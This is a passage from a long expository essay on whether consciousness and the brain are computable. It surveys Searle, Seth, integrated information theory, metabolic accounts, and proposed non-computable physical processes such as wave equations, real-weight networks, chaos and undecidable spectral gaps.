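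Marchal obtained logics of roughly this kind without putting any physics into them, and he treats this as the beginning of a confirmation of mechanism. The test is to work out the rules of these logics in more detail and compare them with the rules physicists have found. In 2004 he listed some questions he could not yet answer, including whether his logics violate Bell's inequality, which limits the correlations between distant measurements. Quantum systems exceed this limit in experiments, so logics that respected it would conflict with the results.

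This is a real test, but the agreement so far is weak evidence. Quantum mechanics was already known, so Marchal knew what he was hoping to find. He tried several definitions, and all of them gave quantum-like logics. He admitted that he did not know whether this was good or bad news for mechanism. There are also many quantum logics to compare them with. Rules about certainty do not give the strength of gravity, the mass of an electron, or even the odds for a measurement whose outcome is uncertain.

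In Rudnyi's thread Marchal said that if observation contradicted the logic, then either mechanism is false, or we live in a malevolent simulation, or some magic is at work. He added that the movie-graph argument makes the appeal to magic a version of one of the other two. In *Galileo!*, a thread that Thrift started in 2019, Marchal said that if physics had turned out to be Newtonian, that would have been an argument against mechanism. Someone determined to keep mechanism could have concluded instead that we live in a designed simulation, but Marchal found that too conspiratorial.

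His list omits a more ordinary possibility, that he translated mechanism into logic incorrectly. He chose the definitions of certainty himself, and some of them rest on the idea that knowledge is belief that happens to be true, which comes from a dialogue by Plato and is controversial among philosophers. A mechanist faced with a bad result could reject the definitions and still accept the doctor's offer.

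A bad result would also not show that Penrose is right, and a good one would not rule out his view, because a non-computable brain might exist in a world with the same quantum logic. Marchal's argument assumes mechanism, so it has no force for someone who rejects mechanism. In Thrift's thread, Marchal wrote that if the brain is not Turing-emulable, "all options are open".

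## Views on which a simulated brain would not be conscious

Someone can agree that a program could reproduce everything a brain does and still turn down Marchal's doctor, because they think the program would feel nothing. This is position B in Penrose's list. People often confuse it with C, since both deny that a simulated brain would be conscious, but supporters of C also expect the simulation to fail at some point to reproduce what the brain does.

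The words "non-computational" and "non-computable" are easily confused. A process is non-computational if it isn't itself a computation, and non-computable if no program can reproduce its behaviour. Digestion is non-computational, but it may still be computable. Most arguments for B are meant to show that consciousness is non-computational, which doesn't imply that the brain does anything non-computable.

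### Sorting the objections

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify 14 objections to the idea that a digital machine could be conscious in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They disagree among themselves about how good the objections are. One of the two questions they ask about each objection is what feature of the machine it concerns.

- Level 1: which outputs the machine gives for which inputs.
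- Level 2: the method it uses to get from input to output. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods.
- Level 3: the physical structure that carries out the method.

The other question is how much the objection rules out.

- Degree 1: consciousness depends on something besides computation, but a digital machine might have that too.
- Degree 2: a digital machine would face serious obstacles.
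- Degree 3: no digital machine could be conscious.

Penrose's Gödelian argument is at level 1 and degree 3, because it claims that people can do something no program can. The views in this section are at level 3, where Campero and colleagues also put theories about quantum properties, listing them separately from the Gödelian argument. This separation helps in thinking about Orch OR, which would be a form of B without its claim that the outcomes of collapse are non-computable. A program could then reproduce the brain's behaviour but would still lack the collapses.

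### Storms and calculators

In 1980 Searle wrote that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to "leave us all drenched". He saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to have a mind. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, count this remark among several forerunners of recent arguments against the idea that a program could be conscious. The earliest they discuss is Alfred Korzybski's 1933 dictum that "the map is not the territory".

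Searle's main argument was a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People pass in Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass out. His answers read like those of a fluent speaker, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the same program would understand Chinese if it controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, because it would then have the contact with the world that the room lacks. Searle answered that the cameras would just send the man more symbols.

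Searle thought that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He wrote that a thinking machine needs "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". He did not say what these powers are, so his argument cannot show that a given computer lacks them. In Campero and colleagues' terms, this is an objection of degree 1. Searle also accepted that a program could simulate the brain, but he was wrong to think that the Church–Turing thesis guarantees this, as Copeland pointed out.

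Searle's storm comparison assumes what it is meant to prove. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulated hurricane with a simulated desktop calculator, which really does add 2 and 2. A simulation keeps the abstract pattern of a process but not its material, so it preserves things that consist in the pattern, such as addition or money, and loses things that depend on the material, such as a hurricane or a meal. Searle's comparison supports B only if consciousness is like a hurricane in this respect, and someone who holds A thinks it is like a calculator.

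Defenders of A sometimes reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), which argues for a version of B, the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that this reply also begs the question, because it assumes that simulated people can feel. Seth is one of Chandaria's co-authors.

### Does computation need an observer?

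Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tries to explain why consciousness would be like a hurricane, which a simulation can represent but not produce. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that physical systems change continuously and do not come divided into symbols. Someone has to sort their states into a finite set and decide what each one means. Lerchner calls this person the mapmaker and says the mapmaker must already have experiences. He concludes that a computation depends on a conscious being who interprets a physical process, so it cannot be what makes that being conscious. On his view, a program can simulate consciousness by manipulating symbols that stand for it, but to instantiate consciousness, or actually have it, a system must undergo the right physical process.

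Bishop and Nasuto illustrate the role of the mapmaker with an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts if both of its two inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes "and", because the output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes "or", because the output is true when at least one input is. Nothing in the gate determines which reading is correct.

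This shows that the name we give a computation depends on how we interpret it. But the gate's output depends on its inputs in the same way however we label the voltages, and Chalmers's principle ties consciousness to this kind of causal organisation, not to the labels. Bishop and Nasuto cite a similar objection from Ryota Kanai, that a mechanism, unlike a map, doesn't need a mapmaker.

They answer that "the right causal organisation" describes a type that many systems could share, and that types are abstractions, so someone has to decide which systems belong. However, "storm" and "metabolism" also describe types, and nobody concludes that storms need an observer. Bishop and Nasuto say that they identify each instance of consciousness with a particular physical process, not consciousness in general with a type. But they still need a rule for which processes count, and their rule, that the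 process must belong to a self-maintaining metabolism, describes a type.

Lerchner leaves open whether the brain's behaviour is computable. His argument concerns what a computation is, so it does not depend on whether a program could imitate a person perfectly. He also says that it does not rely on "biological exclusivity", and that if an artificial system were ever conscious, its physical constitution would be the reason. The paper's subtitle says that AI cannot instantiate consciousness, but the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that running a program would not make a computer conscious. It does not settle whether the hardware might be conscious for some other reason.

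### Consciousness as a property of living things

Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for a general audience, that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He calls his view biological naturalism, a name he takes from Searle, and defines it as the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Seth's positive case starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly guesses the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when the signals don't match. Seth holds that what people consciously perceive is the brain's current best guess. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body and mainly serve to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits. He thinks these bodily guesses underlie emotion, mood and the sense of being a self. Single cells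 also work to stay alive by constantly rebuilding their own parts, and a computer does nothing comparable. Seth argues that one cannot cleanly separate what a living brain does from what it is.

Seth uses examples from neuroscience to challenge the neuron-replacement argument, which depends on chips doing exactly what neurons do. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so a spike can help maintain the cell as well as carry a signal. Nitric oxide carries signals between neurons by spreading freely through cell membranes, and a chip that replaced a neuron would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places.

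The examples show that the replacement chips would be hard to build, but not that the details that make them hard to build matter to consciousness. Bodily regulation may be how minds evolved without being essential to them, much as flight began with animals but does not require a metabolism. Seth says his arguments make it less plausible that computation is sufficient for consciousness, but acknowledges that they do not disprove it. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories and more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. Campero and colleagues therefore place him at degree 2.

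Seth is undecided on computability and regards every version of the physical Church–Turing thesis as a conjecture. His arguments are compatible with a modest version, which says that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. He is unconvinced by the bold version, which covers everything that physical systems do. He lists processes with continuous quantities, randomness or chaos among the things that Turing machines cannot compute exactly. None of these features alone makes a process non-computable, and he grants that programs can approximate some of the processes, so the examples don't commit him to C. He also considers the possibility that some biological forms of intelligence will never be adequately simulated. If no possible program could simulate them adequately, and consciousness depended on the same biological processes, his view would become a version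 of C.

### Two counters that behave alike

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed with colleagues, gives a more exact reason for denying that ordinary computers are conscious. It assigns each system a quantity called Φ (phi), which depends on how much the system's parts affect one another as a single whole. Two systems can behave identically but have different values of Φ.

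A small example is a pair of devices that each light a lamp on every fourth tick of a clock. Each device has two switches that can be on (1) or off (0).

- In the ring, switches A and B control each other. At each tick, B copies the state A was in, and A takes the opposite of the state B was in. The lamp is on when A is off and B is on.
- In the chain, switch C flips at every tick, whatever D is doing. D flips only if C was on. The lamp is on when both are on.

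| Tick | Ring (A, B) | Chain (C, D) | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | off |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | off |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | off |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | on |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | off |

Someone watching the lamps could never tell the devices apart. But in the ring each switch affects the other, while in the chain D has no effect on C. Under the theory, the ring is therefore a single system with some Φ, and the chain is two smaller systems. Campero and colleagues reproduce a larger example from the theory's literature, in which three circuits, each with three units, all count to eight. One has a high Φ, another has a lower Φ, and the third splits into two smaller systems.

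A laptop could run a simulation of the ring. Chalmers has asked why the laptop would not then have the ring's Φ, since the theory uses whichever level of description gives a system the highest Φ. Campero and colleagues answer that the simulated switches affect each other only through the hardware, such as a processor that carries out one step after another, and this keeps Φ low at every level. They place the theory at degree 3. The obstacle is the hardware's wiring rather than its silicon, so it seems that a machine whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do could be conscious.

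Inactive parts also count towards Φ because they affect how the system would respond. A supporter of the theory can therefore reject Maudlin's claim that idle machinery makes no difference to experience. This position has the same drawback as Maloney's reply, which is that two brains could go through identical events but differ in consciousness.

Integrated information theory is the clearest example of B. If signals in a system travel only forwards, with no loops, its Φ is zero. Yet for any pairing of inputs with outputs, engineers could in principle build a loop-free system that produces it. The theory therefore implies that an entirely unconscious machine could behave just as a person does, and critics base the "unfolding argument" against it on this implication. The theory does not require non-computable behaviour, and a program can calculate the probabilities it uses to describe how a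 system's parts change state.

### Metabolism and the zombie mouse

Bishop and Nasuto combine Searle's and Lerchner's arguments with a biological account of what consciousness requires. They argue that a conscious system must have a metabolism that forms a closed loop, in which the whole system's activity produces and repairs every part. Such a system has something at stake because it stops existing if the loop fails, so hunger matters to an animal in a way that a low-battery warning does not matter to a robot. They allow that engineers might one day build such a system, but they think no computer running a program would qualify.

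They also appeal to the biologist Robert Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie, who argued mathematically that this kind of closure is all or nothing, so adding components to a machine will never gradually turn it into a living system. Even if the mathematics is right, it distinguishes two kinds of organisation without showing that consciousness depends on the difference.

Their experimental example has a similar problem. Nasuto and colleagues connected a mobile robot to a culture of living rat neurons, which received signals from its sensors and sent back commands. Bishop and Nasuto report that the system showed no evidence of agency or understanding, and they conclude that living tissue is not enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. But they also deny that behaviour reveals whether a system is conscious, and describe a "zombie mouse" that avoids predators and looks for food exactly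 as a real mouse does but has no experiences. On that view, the robot system's apparent lack of agency and understanding is only weak evidence that it was not conscious.

The zombie mouse belongs to position B, because its behaviour doesn't reveal that it lacks consciousness. But at the end of the paper, Bishop and Nasuto say that some human abilities are "in principle inaccessible" to systems that only manipulate symbols, which is the kind of claim C makes. They move towards C while trying to avoid the main difficulty for every version of B, which is the conclusion that consciousness has no effects.

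### The problem of identical reports

Suppose that a program emulates the brain of a woman with toothache. When she says that her tooth is throbbing, the simulation outputs the same sentence. If they are asked whether they are sure, the answer from both is that nothing could be more certain. According to B, only the woman feels pain. A simulation of Searle's brain would likewise output his arguments that simulations have no minds.

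The program produced its sentence without any pain, and its steps correspond to the steps in the woman's brain. So her pain does not seem to be needed to explain why she spoke. This suggests epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences are by-products with no effects. If that is true, pain does not cause people to say they are in pain, and their reports are correct only by luck.

Supporters of B can answer that this reasoning is too quick to draw a conclusion about the person from the simulation. A program can work out which houses a flood will reach without using any water, but water does the damage in the real street. Similarly, pain may be a physical process in the woman's brain that causes her to speak, while a different process plays the corresponding role in the computer. Searle can give this answer because he attributes the mind to the brain's causal powers, and Bishop and Nasuto can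 give it because they identify each experience with a physical process. Supporters of integrated information theory can point to the counters, where different arrangements of causes light the same lamp.

This is a good answer to the charge that experience does nothing, but it does not explain why people's reports are a reliable guide to their experiences. If B is right, what the woman says depends only on the pattern that she shares with the simulation. Without the extra physical ingredient that makes her conscious, she would still insist that she was in pain, as long as the pattern stayed the same. She may reply that she feels the pain and doesn't infer it from her own words, but the simulation would say that too.

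Seth can respond with his view that consciousness, unlike intelligence, is not primarily about what a system does. On this view, people can use shared biology as well as behaviour to judge whether others are conscious, and a machine's reports count for little by themselves. He also distrusts thought experiments that ask people to imagine a perfect silicon brain when there is good reason to think that nobody could build one. That is a fair objection to thought experiments about replacing neurons with chips, but it doesn't remove the problem for anyone who accepts that the brain is Turing-emulable, because they agree that a program could in principle give the same reports.

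Bishop and Nasuto instead look for a way consciousness could change what the brain does. Besides Orch OR, they cite the neurophysiologist John Eccles, who noted that chance affects whether a nerve ending releases its chemical signal, and proposed that the mind selects among the possible outcomes. They also cite Tom Froese's irruption theory, according to which consciousness can influence events when physics leaves several futures open. They argue that if human consciousness has such effects, no purely computational system could do everything a conscious person can.

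A program might still reproduce a person's behaviour if the mind affected the brain. Programs already calculate the effects of water, for example. If the mind shifted the odds of neurotransmitter release at a nerve ending in some regular way, a program could use the shifted odds. The mind's influence would have to be non-computable to put the person's behaviour beyond every program. Of the three proposals, Orch OR is the one Penrose designed to include a non-computable influence.

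Position C gives consciousness a role in behaviour, because a programmed imitation of a person would eventually behave differently from the original. It requires the physical Church–Turing thesis to be false and the brain to use a law of physics that nobody has found. C also leaves part of the problem unsolved. As Maudlin pointed out, some program would output everything that a given person says in a lifetime, including every complaint about toothache. Penrose can say that such a program would fail in other conversations, but he still has to explain why the same words would be true from the person and false from the program. B needs no new physics, but its supporters have to accept that even the closest examination of a system's behaviour might never reveal whether it is conscious.

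## Whether physics contains non-computable processes that a brain could use

Position C would be easier to defend if known physics already contained a process that no program can emulate. Penrose expects to find one only in a future theory. But mathematicians and physicists have described several systems that obey known equations and seem to behave in ways no Turing machine can emulate. Copeland and colleagues suggest that a non-computable brain might even be consistent with present quantum mechanics. The systems described so far are all idealised, which leaves open whether a warm, noisy brain of limited size could do the same.

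In 1980 Robin Gandy, Turing's doctoral student, proved a theorem that helps narrow the search for non-computable processes. It covers machines made of separate parts that change in steps according to fixed rules. The parts have a minimum size and no influence travels faster than light, so in one step each part can respond only to a limited number of neighbours. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything these machines can, however many parts change at once. One such machine is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It is a grid of cells that are on or off, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours.

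Gandy's theorem implies that a non-computable machine must break at least one of the theorem's conditions. Most proposals for such machines do so by relying on infinitely many steps or unlimited precision. The theorem does not cover brains, because their voltages vary continuously and their molecules move at random.

### Infinitely many steps

Some solutions of Einstein's equations allow a computer to run forever on one path through spacetime while an observer on another path can receive signals from its entire future within an hour on her own clock. The method is the same as for a machine that keeps halving the time per step. She writes down 0, has the computer run a program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the computer signals within the hour that the program has halted.

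Both machines are ordinary digital computers, but together they solve the halting problem. Copeland and colleagues explain that Gandy's theorem doesn't apply because, if no signal arrives, the computer has no last step from which the observer's final 0 could follow.

István Németi and colleagues have worked out a version that uses a huge, slowly rotating black hole, and they suggested in 2009 that people might one day build it. It would require a computer that has unlimited memory and energy and never breaks down. John Earman and John Norton pointed out in 1993 that signals can gain energy without limit on their way to the observer, so even faint radiation might destroy her. Németi's group has replied to such objections, and Copeland and colleagues treat the matter as unsettled.

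The question is much easier to settle for brains. Gravity makes clocks at the top and bottom of a person's head differ in rate by only about one part in 10¹⁷. Neurons also have no way to receive the results of an endless computation.

Newton's theory of gravity also allows infinitely many events in a finite time. Cooper's *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) cites work by Donald Saari and Jeff Xia on five bodies that fly off to infinity in a finite time. The bodies must have no size, so that they can release unlimited energy by moving ever closer together, whereas real bodies would collide. Cooper also mentions that the logician Georg Kreisel suggested in 1970, without proof, that a collision problem of this general kind might compute a non-computable function.

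### A wave that encodes the halting problem

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the standard wave equation in three dimensions can turn a computable starting state into a non-computable one. A simplified version of their construction uses a sound wave that converges on a point.

Suppose the starting pressure depends only on the distance from a central point and is not yet changing. In suitable units, the pressure at the centre after one second equals the starting pressure at distance 1 plus the rate at which the starting pressure changes with distance there. The construction makes this rate non-computable.

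1. Run all programs a little at a time, as Marchal's dovetailer does, and list the ones that halt in the order in which they do so.
2. For the nth program on the list, add a ripple to the starting pressure around distance 1. If the program is number a, give the ripple a slope of 10⁻ᵃ at distance 1, but no height there. Make it so narrow that it never rises above 10⁻ⁿ anywhere.
3. The starting pressure is computable. To calculate it to 20 decimal places, a program needs only the first 20 or so ripples, because the rest are too low to matter.
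4. After one second, the pressure at the centre is the sum of all the slopes. Its decimal place number a is 1 if program a halts, and 0 if it doesn't. No program can print these digits, because it would solve the halting problem.

The construction works because a ripple can be steep without being high. A program with a small number a might halt only after an enormous time. Its ripple would then hardly affect the starting pressure but would change an early digit of the final pressure.

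In 2002 Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied that Pour-El and Richards's result depends on how one describes the starting wave. They proved that a program can calculate the later wave if its data include the slopes of the starting wave as well as the heights. The starting wave in the example is not computable by that standard. They proved a similar result for descriptions that measure differences between waves over whole regions instead of point by point, and concluded that the theorem probably does not help anyone build a wave computer that can compute things a Turing machine cannot.

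The non-computable value also occurs only at an exact point. Any real detector has some width, so it measures an average over a small region, which a program can calculate. The ripples have to become narrower without limit, but air consists of molecules, and a neuron's voltage depends on ions. Ripples narrower than an ion correspond to nothing in a brain. Without them, only finitely many ripples remain, and the final pressure is computable.

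### Neural networks with exact weights

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied artificial neural networks in which each unit multiplies its inputs by exact connection strengths, called weights, adds the results and passes on a value between 0 and 1. These networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if all the weights are fractions. But if the weights can be any real numbers, then for any endless list of yes-or-no questions, including every case of the halting problem, some network can answer them all given enough time.

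It can do so because one real number can store infinitely many answers. The number from the wave example has a 1 in decimal place a if program a halts and a 0 otherwise. A network with this number as a weight can read off the digits one at a time by repeatedly multiplying by ten and removing the leading digit. The logician Martin Davis objected that such a network produces non-computable results only because someone has put a non-computable number into it. Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem doesn't explain how a brain would acquire such a number.

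A brain would also have to store the number very precisely, since the answer for program 100 is in the hundredth decimal place. A connection between neurons could store about three decimal digits if its strength depended on how many of a thousand receptor molecules were working.

Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that any noise in the units' values, however small, reduces such networks to the power of finite automata if their answers have to be reliable. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape, so it is weaker than a Turing machine. Noise blurs values that are close together, so the network can reliably tell only finitely many apart. Maass and Orponen's model also covers networks of neurons that communicate by spikes, as those in brains do. The theorem does not rule out that the noise itself follows a non-computable law, which is closer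 to what Penrose has in mind.

Syropoulos (2009), in *Can we debug the Universe?*, mentions Siegelmann's networks while arguing more broadly that minds go beyond Turing machines. His main example is Fermat's last theorem, that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. A program that checks the numbers one by one will never finish, but Andrew Wiles settled the question. However, Wiles did so with a finite proof, and a program that lists all the proofs in a suitable formal system would eventually reach a formal version of it.

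Syropoulos also cites Peter Kugel's proposal that part of the mind is a trial-and-error machine, which can change its answers. When asked whether a program halts, the machine starts with "no" and switches to "yes" if the program halts. Its final answer is always right, but nobody can tell whether a "no" is final. An ordinary program can do this, so a brain that worked this way would still be Turing-emulable.

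### Coin tosses and quantum computers

Brains contain plenty of randomness, but this does not help them compute anything new. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a machine that can flip a fair coin computes only functions that ordinary machines can compute.

The simplest case is a machine that tosses a coin at every step and answers each yes-or-no question correctly with a probability of at least two-thirds. An ordinary program can find the same answers without a coin. It works out what the machine would do for both results of one toss, then for all four results of two tosses, and so on, until more than half of the sequences of a given length have led to the same answer. That answer must be right, because at most a third of the sequences can lead to the wrong one.

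Cooper cites a model by Cristian Calude and Karl Svozil in which the results of quantum measurements form a non-computable sequence. This is compatible with the 1956 theorem because nobody can choose which non-computable sequence the measurements produce, so nobody can use it to look up whether a program halts.

The theorem requires the coin to be fair, or at least its bias to be a computable number. If the probability of heads were the number from the wave example, a machine could toss the coin many times, count the heads and gradually work out which programs halt. But each extra decimal place takes about a hundred times as many tosses. Ten places would take roughly 10²⁰ tosses, or about three billion years at a thousand tosses a second. The bias would have to stay constant to within one part in ten billion throughout, but the chance that a nerve ending releases its chemical signal changes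 with temperature and recent activity.

Quantum computers don't compute any new functions either, as David Deutsch explained in 1985 when he described a universal one. Their basic unit, the qubit, can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. The state of three qubits is described by eight amplitudes, one for each combination from 000 to 111. Each operation replaces these amplitudes with new ones according to fixed arithmetical rules, which a person could follow with pencil and paper, given enough time.

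The list doubles in length with each extra qubit. For 300 qubits it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No actual computer could store it, but a Turing machine has unlimited tape. Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers, but they can't solve non-computable problems. So even if microtubules performed standard quantum computations, a program could emulate them. Cooper quotes Andrew Hodges's observation that quantum computing has relied on the smooth development of the quantum state and has made no serious use of its collapse, which is where Penrose expects to find new physics.

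### Chaos and rounding errors

Chaotic systems have led some writers to doubt that digital computers can reproduce a brain. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes chaos as a blow to Pierre-Simon Laplace's dream of a "demon" that could predict the whole future from the present. In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, the science writer Roger Highfield (2026) relies on work by Peter Coveney, Bruce Boghosian and Hongyan Wang, who found that computers can get even very simple chaotic systems badly wrong. Highfield adds that extra digits of precision do not fix the problem.

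One of their systems takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, discards anything before the decimal point and repeats. Starting from 0.1, the exact values cycle through 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 forever. Most computers store numbers in a format called double precision, which keeps 53 significant binary digits. They cannot store 0.1 exactly, so they use a number that is larger by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, and this error doubles at every step.

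| Step | Exact value | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1000000 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.6000061 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.4062500 |
| 52 | 0.6 | 0.6250000 |
| 54 | 0.4 | 0.5000000 |
| 55 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 56 | 0.6 | 0 |

In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal, and the rule then discards the digit before the point. The computer runs out of digits after about 53 steps, and the result stays at zero from then on. The number 0.1 takes 55 steps to reach zero because its binary form begins with zeros. In quadruple precision, which has 113 binary digits, 0.1 reaches zero at step 115.

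Highfield is right that more precision does not cure the fault if the number of digits is fixed in advance, but a program can use as many digits as each step requires. A program that stores 0.1 as the fraction 1/10 gets every step right. For a starting number such as √2 − 1, which cannot be written as a fraction, a program can calculate more digits as it needs them. It needs about 1,010 binary digits to get step 1,000 right to ten binary places, and about a million for step 1,000,000. The doubling rule is therefore Turing-emulable, and a popular number format causes the collapse to zero.

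Highfield also reports that other multipliers produce results that look plausible but contain significant errors. These errors matter to scientists who use standard arithmetic to study the average behaviour of a chaotic system. Someone who needs only the typical behaviour of the doubling rule can also have the program choose a new last binary digit at random at each step, because the binary digits of a random starting number are like coin tosses. The program then reproduces the rule's statistics exactly and never runs out of digits.

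A brain is more like this second program. Random molecular motion constantly disturbs its voltages, so the distant decimal places of their earlier values soon stop mattering. A simulation would need the right kind of noise, but it would not have to track any voltage to infinitely many decimal places.

Highfield frames his argument in terms of analogue computation, which uses continuous quantities such as voltages or waves. Campero and colleagues distinguish the idea that consciousness needs analogue processing from the idea that it needs something non-computable. On the analogue view, a digital computer could emulate the brain's waves but would lack the analogue processing that consciousness needs. This is a version of position B, and showing that digital simulations of chaos fail would not strengthen it.

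In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a broader argument that includes chaos. They describe the brain as a complex system that is constantly driven by outside energy, behaves differently depending on context, and has parts that can come to interact in new ways. They argue that nobody can write a mathematical model that adequately predicts such a system, and that computers can run only what people can model mathematically.

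Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that no manageable set of equations describes a whole mind. But a process is Turing-emulable if a suitable program exists, whether or not anyone can find it. A program might simulate the brain's molecules without any theory of how the mind works. The data and computing time required may always make this impractical, in which case nobody will ever copy a brain. Even so, that would not mean that the brain does anything non-computable. To establish that, they would have to show that the laws governing the molecules are non-computable, or that the brain's behaviour does not follow from what its molecules do.

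### Undecidable questions about materials

In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no program can always determine whether a quantum material is gapped or gapless. A gapped material has a definite difference, called the spectral gap, between its lowest possible energy and the next level up, while a gapless material's possible energies continue upwards from the lowest without a break. Whether a material is gapped strongly affects how it behaves.

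The proof is about flat, infinite lattices of atoms in which each atom interacts only with its neighbours. Cubitt and colleagues showed how to choose the interactions so that the lattice is gapped or gapless depending on whether a particular program halts. A program that could always determine from a description of the interactions whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

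Infinite lattices do not exist, and a program can calculate the possible energies of any finite one. But a lattice may look gapless at every size studied and become gapped at a larger size, and no program can calculate in general how large it has to be. An experimenter looking for this change would have to keep building larger samples without knowing whether it would ever happen. A brain has a fixed size, so its behaviour cannot depend on how an endlessly growing version of it would behave.

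Other undecidable questions in physics involve unlimited time rather than unlimited size. Jens Eisert, Markus Müller and Christian Gogolin proved in 2012 that no program can always determine whether a repeated quantum measurement has some sequence of results that can never occur. But a program can calculate the probability of any particular finite sequence.

Copeland and colleagues add a "super-bold" form to the bold physical Church–Turing thesis. Under the super-bold form, a Turing machine can simulate every physical system and also answer every question about its behaviour, such as whether the solar system is stable. The spectral gap result counts against this form, though Cubitt and colleagues admit that their lattices are highly artificial.

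Copeland and colleagues also think the result "tends to indicate" that a non-computable brain might be consistent with present quantum mechanics. This does not follow. Penrose needs the bold form to be false, but a program can simulate each of Cubitt's finite lattices from one moment to the next.

### The claim that undecidability rules out a computable universe

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and two other physicists (2025) use results of this kind to argue that no program could simulate the universe. They assume that a final theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system, with axioms about quantum states and spacetime and mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Their argument then has four steps.

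1. The system would be consistent and would include arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem there would be truths it could not prove. They suggest that some of these are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
2. A complete theory must account for these facts too. They add a "truth predicate", which labels statements as true, including many that the axioms cannot prove. No program could list all the statements that it labels true.
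3. They treat undecidable problems in physics, including the spectral gap, as evidence that this extra layer exists in nature.
4. A simulation would be a program, so it would leave the extra layer out. Therefore the universe is not a simulation.

The university called this a mathematical proof in its announcement, which Castanet published under the title *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation*.

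Faizal and colleagues' argument that the universe can't be a simulation confuses running a system with proving things about it. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a short preprint by an independent author, illustrates this with the Game of Life. An ordinary laptop can run the game, although no program can determine in general whether a pattern will ever settle down. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that getting from one physical state to the next requires solving an undecidable problem. Redden cites the Church–Turing thesis as the reason nobody has shown that such a process could exist. This is close to the Church–Turing fallacy and weakens his case slightly, but his main point doesn't depend on it.

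A commenter called Demystifier made a related objection in the Physics Forums thread *The Universe is No Simulation*. A simulation runs one starting state for a finite time. It has to do arithmetic but not prove general theorems about all numbers, so Gödel's theorem does not limit it.

Being unprovable is also different from being non-computable. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) is about whether quantum systems of every size have a lowest-energy state that also minimises the energy of each local interaction. As the title indicates, this property can be decidable even where the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle it. The two are compatible because, for any single yes-or-no question, some program prints the right answer, even if nobody can prove which answer that is.

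Faizal and colleagues also misstate a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about complexity, which here means the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. The theorem says that a formal system cannot prove of any specific text that its complexity exceeds a certain limit. Faizal and colleagues write instead that the system cannot decide any sentence whose own complexity exceeds the limit. That is false, because if N is a number with a billion random digits, the sentence "N = N" is extremely complex and trivially provable.

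Their third step treats theorems about infinite models as if they were observations. Skeptophilia's *The incomplete algorithm* (2025) quotes the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's reply that nobody has measured a provably uncomputable quantity, and that the known examples all involve something infinite, such as infinitely many atoms. She half-seriously reversed the argument, suggesting that our failure to find such a quantity might be a sign that we are part of an algorithm. That does not follow either, since an unsimulated universe could also contain only computable quantities.

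In a 2025 Everything List thread that Standish named after the paper, Brent Meeker suggested a simpler reason why the universe might not be algorithmic, which is that it contains true randomness. Standish answered with Marchal's duplication argument, in which a program that follows fixed rules produces results that look random to the people inside it. Even a truly random universe would be Turing-emulable if a program could calculate its probabilities.

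Faizal and colleagues cite Penrose's Gödelian argument as showing that people can grasp truths beyond formal proof, and they refer to Orch OR's claim that quantum collapse gives human minds this ability, but their paper offers no new evidence for either claim. The undecidable problems it lists are all compatible with a brain that a program could emulate.

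## Whether a non-computable basis for consciousness could be tested

Known physics contains no non-computable process that a brain could plausibly use, so Penrose's proposal depends on physics that nobody has written down. Critics add that it is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count decisively against it. This complaint covers two problems. It may be impossible to tell whether anything in the brain is non-computable, and even if someone found such a process, it may be impossible to tell whether it has anything to do with experience. People who think the brain is an ordinary computer face a version of each problem.

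### Any finite record fits some program

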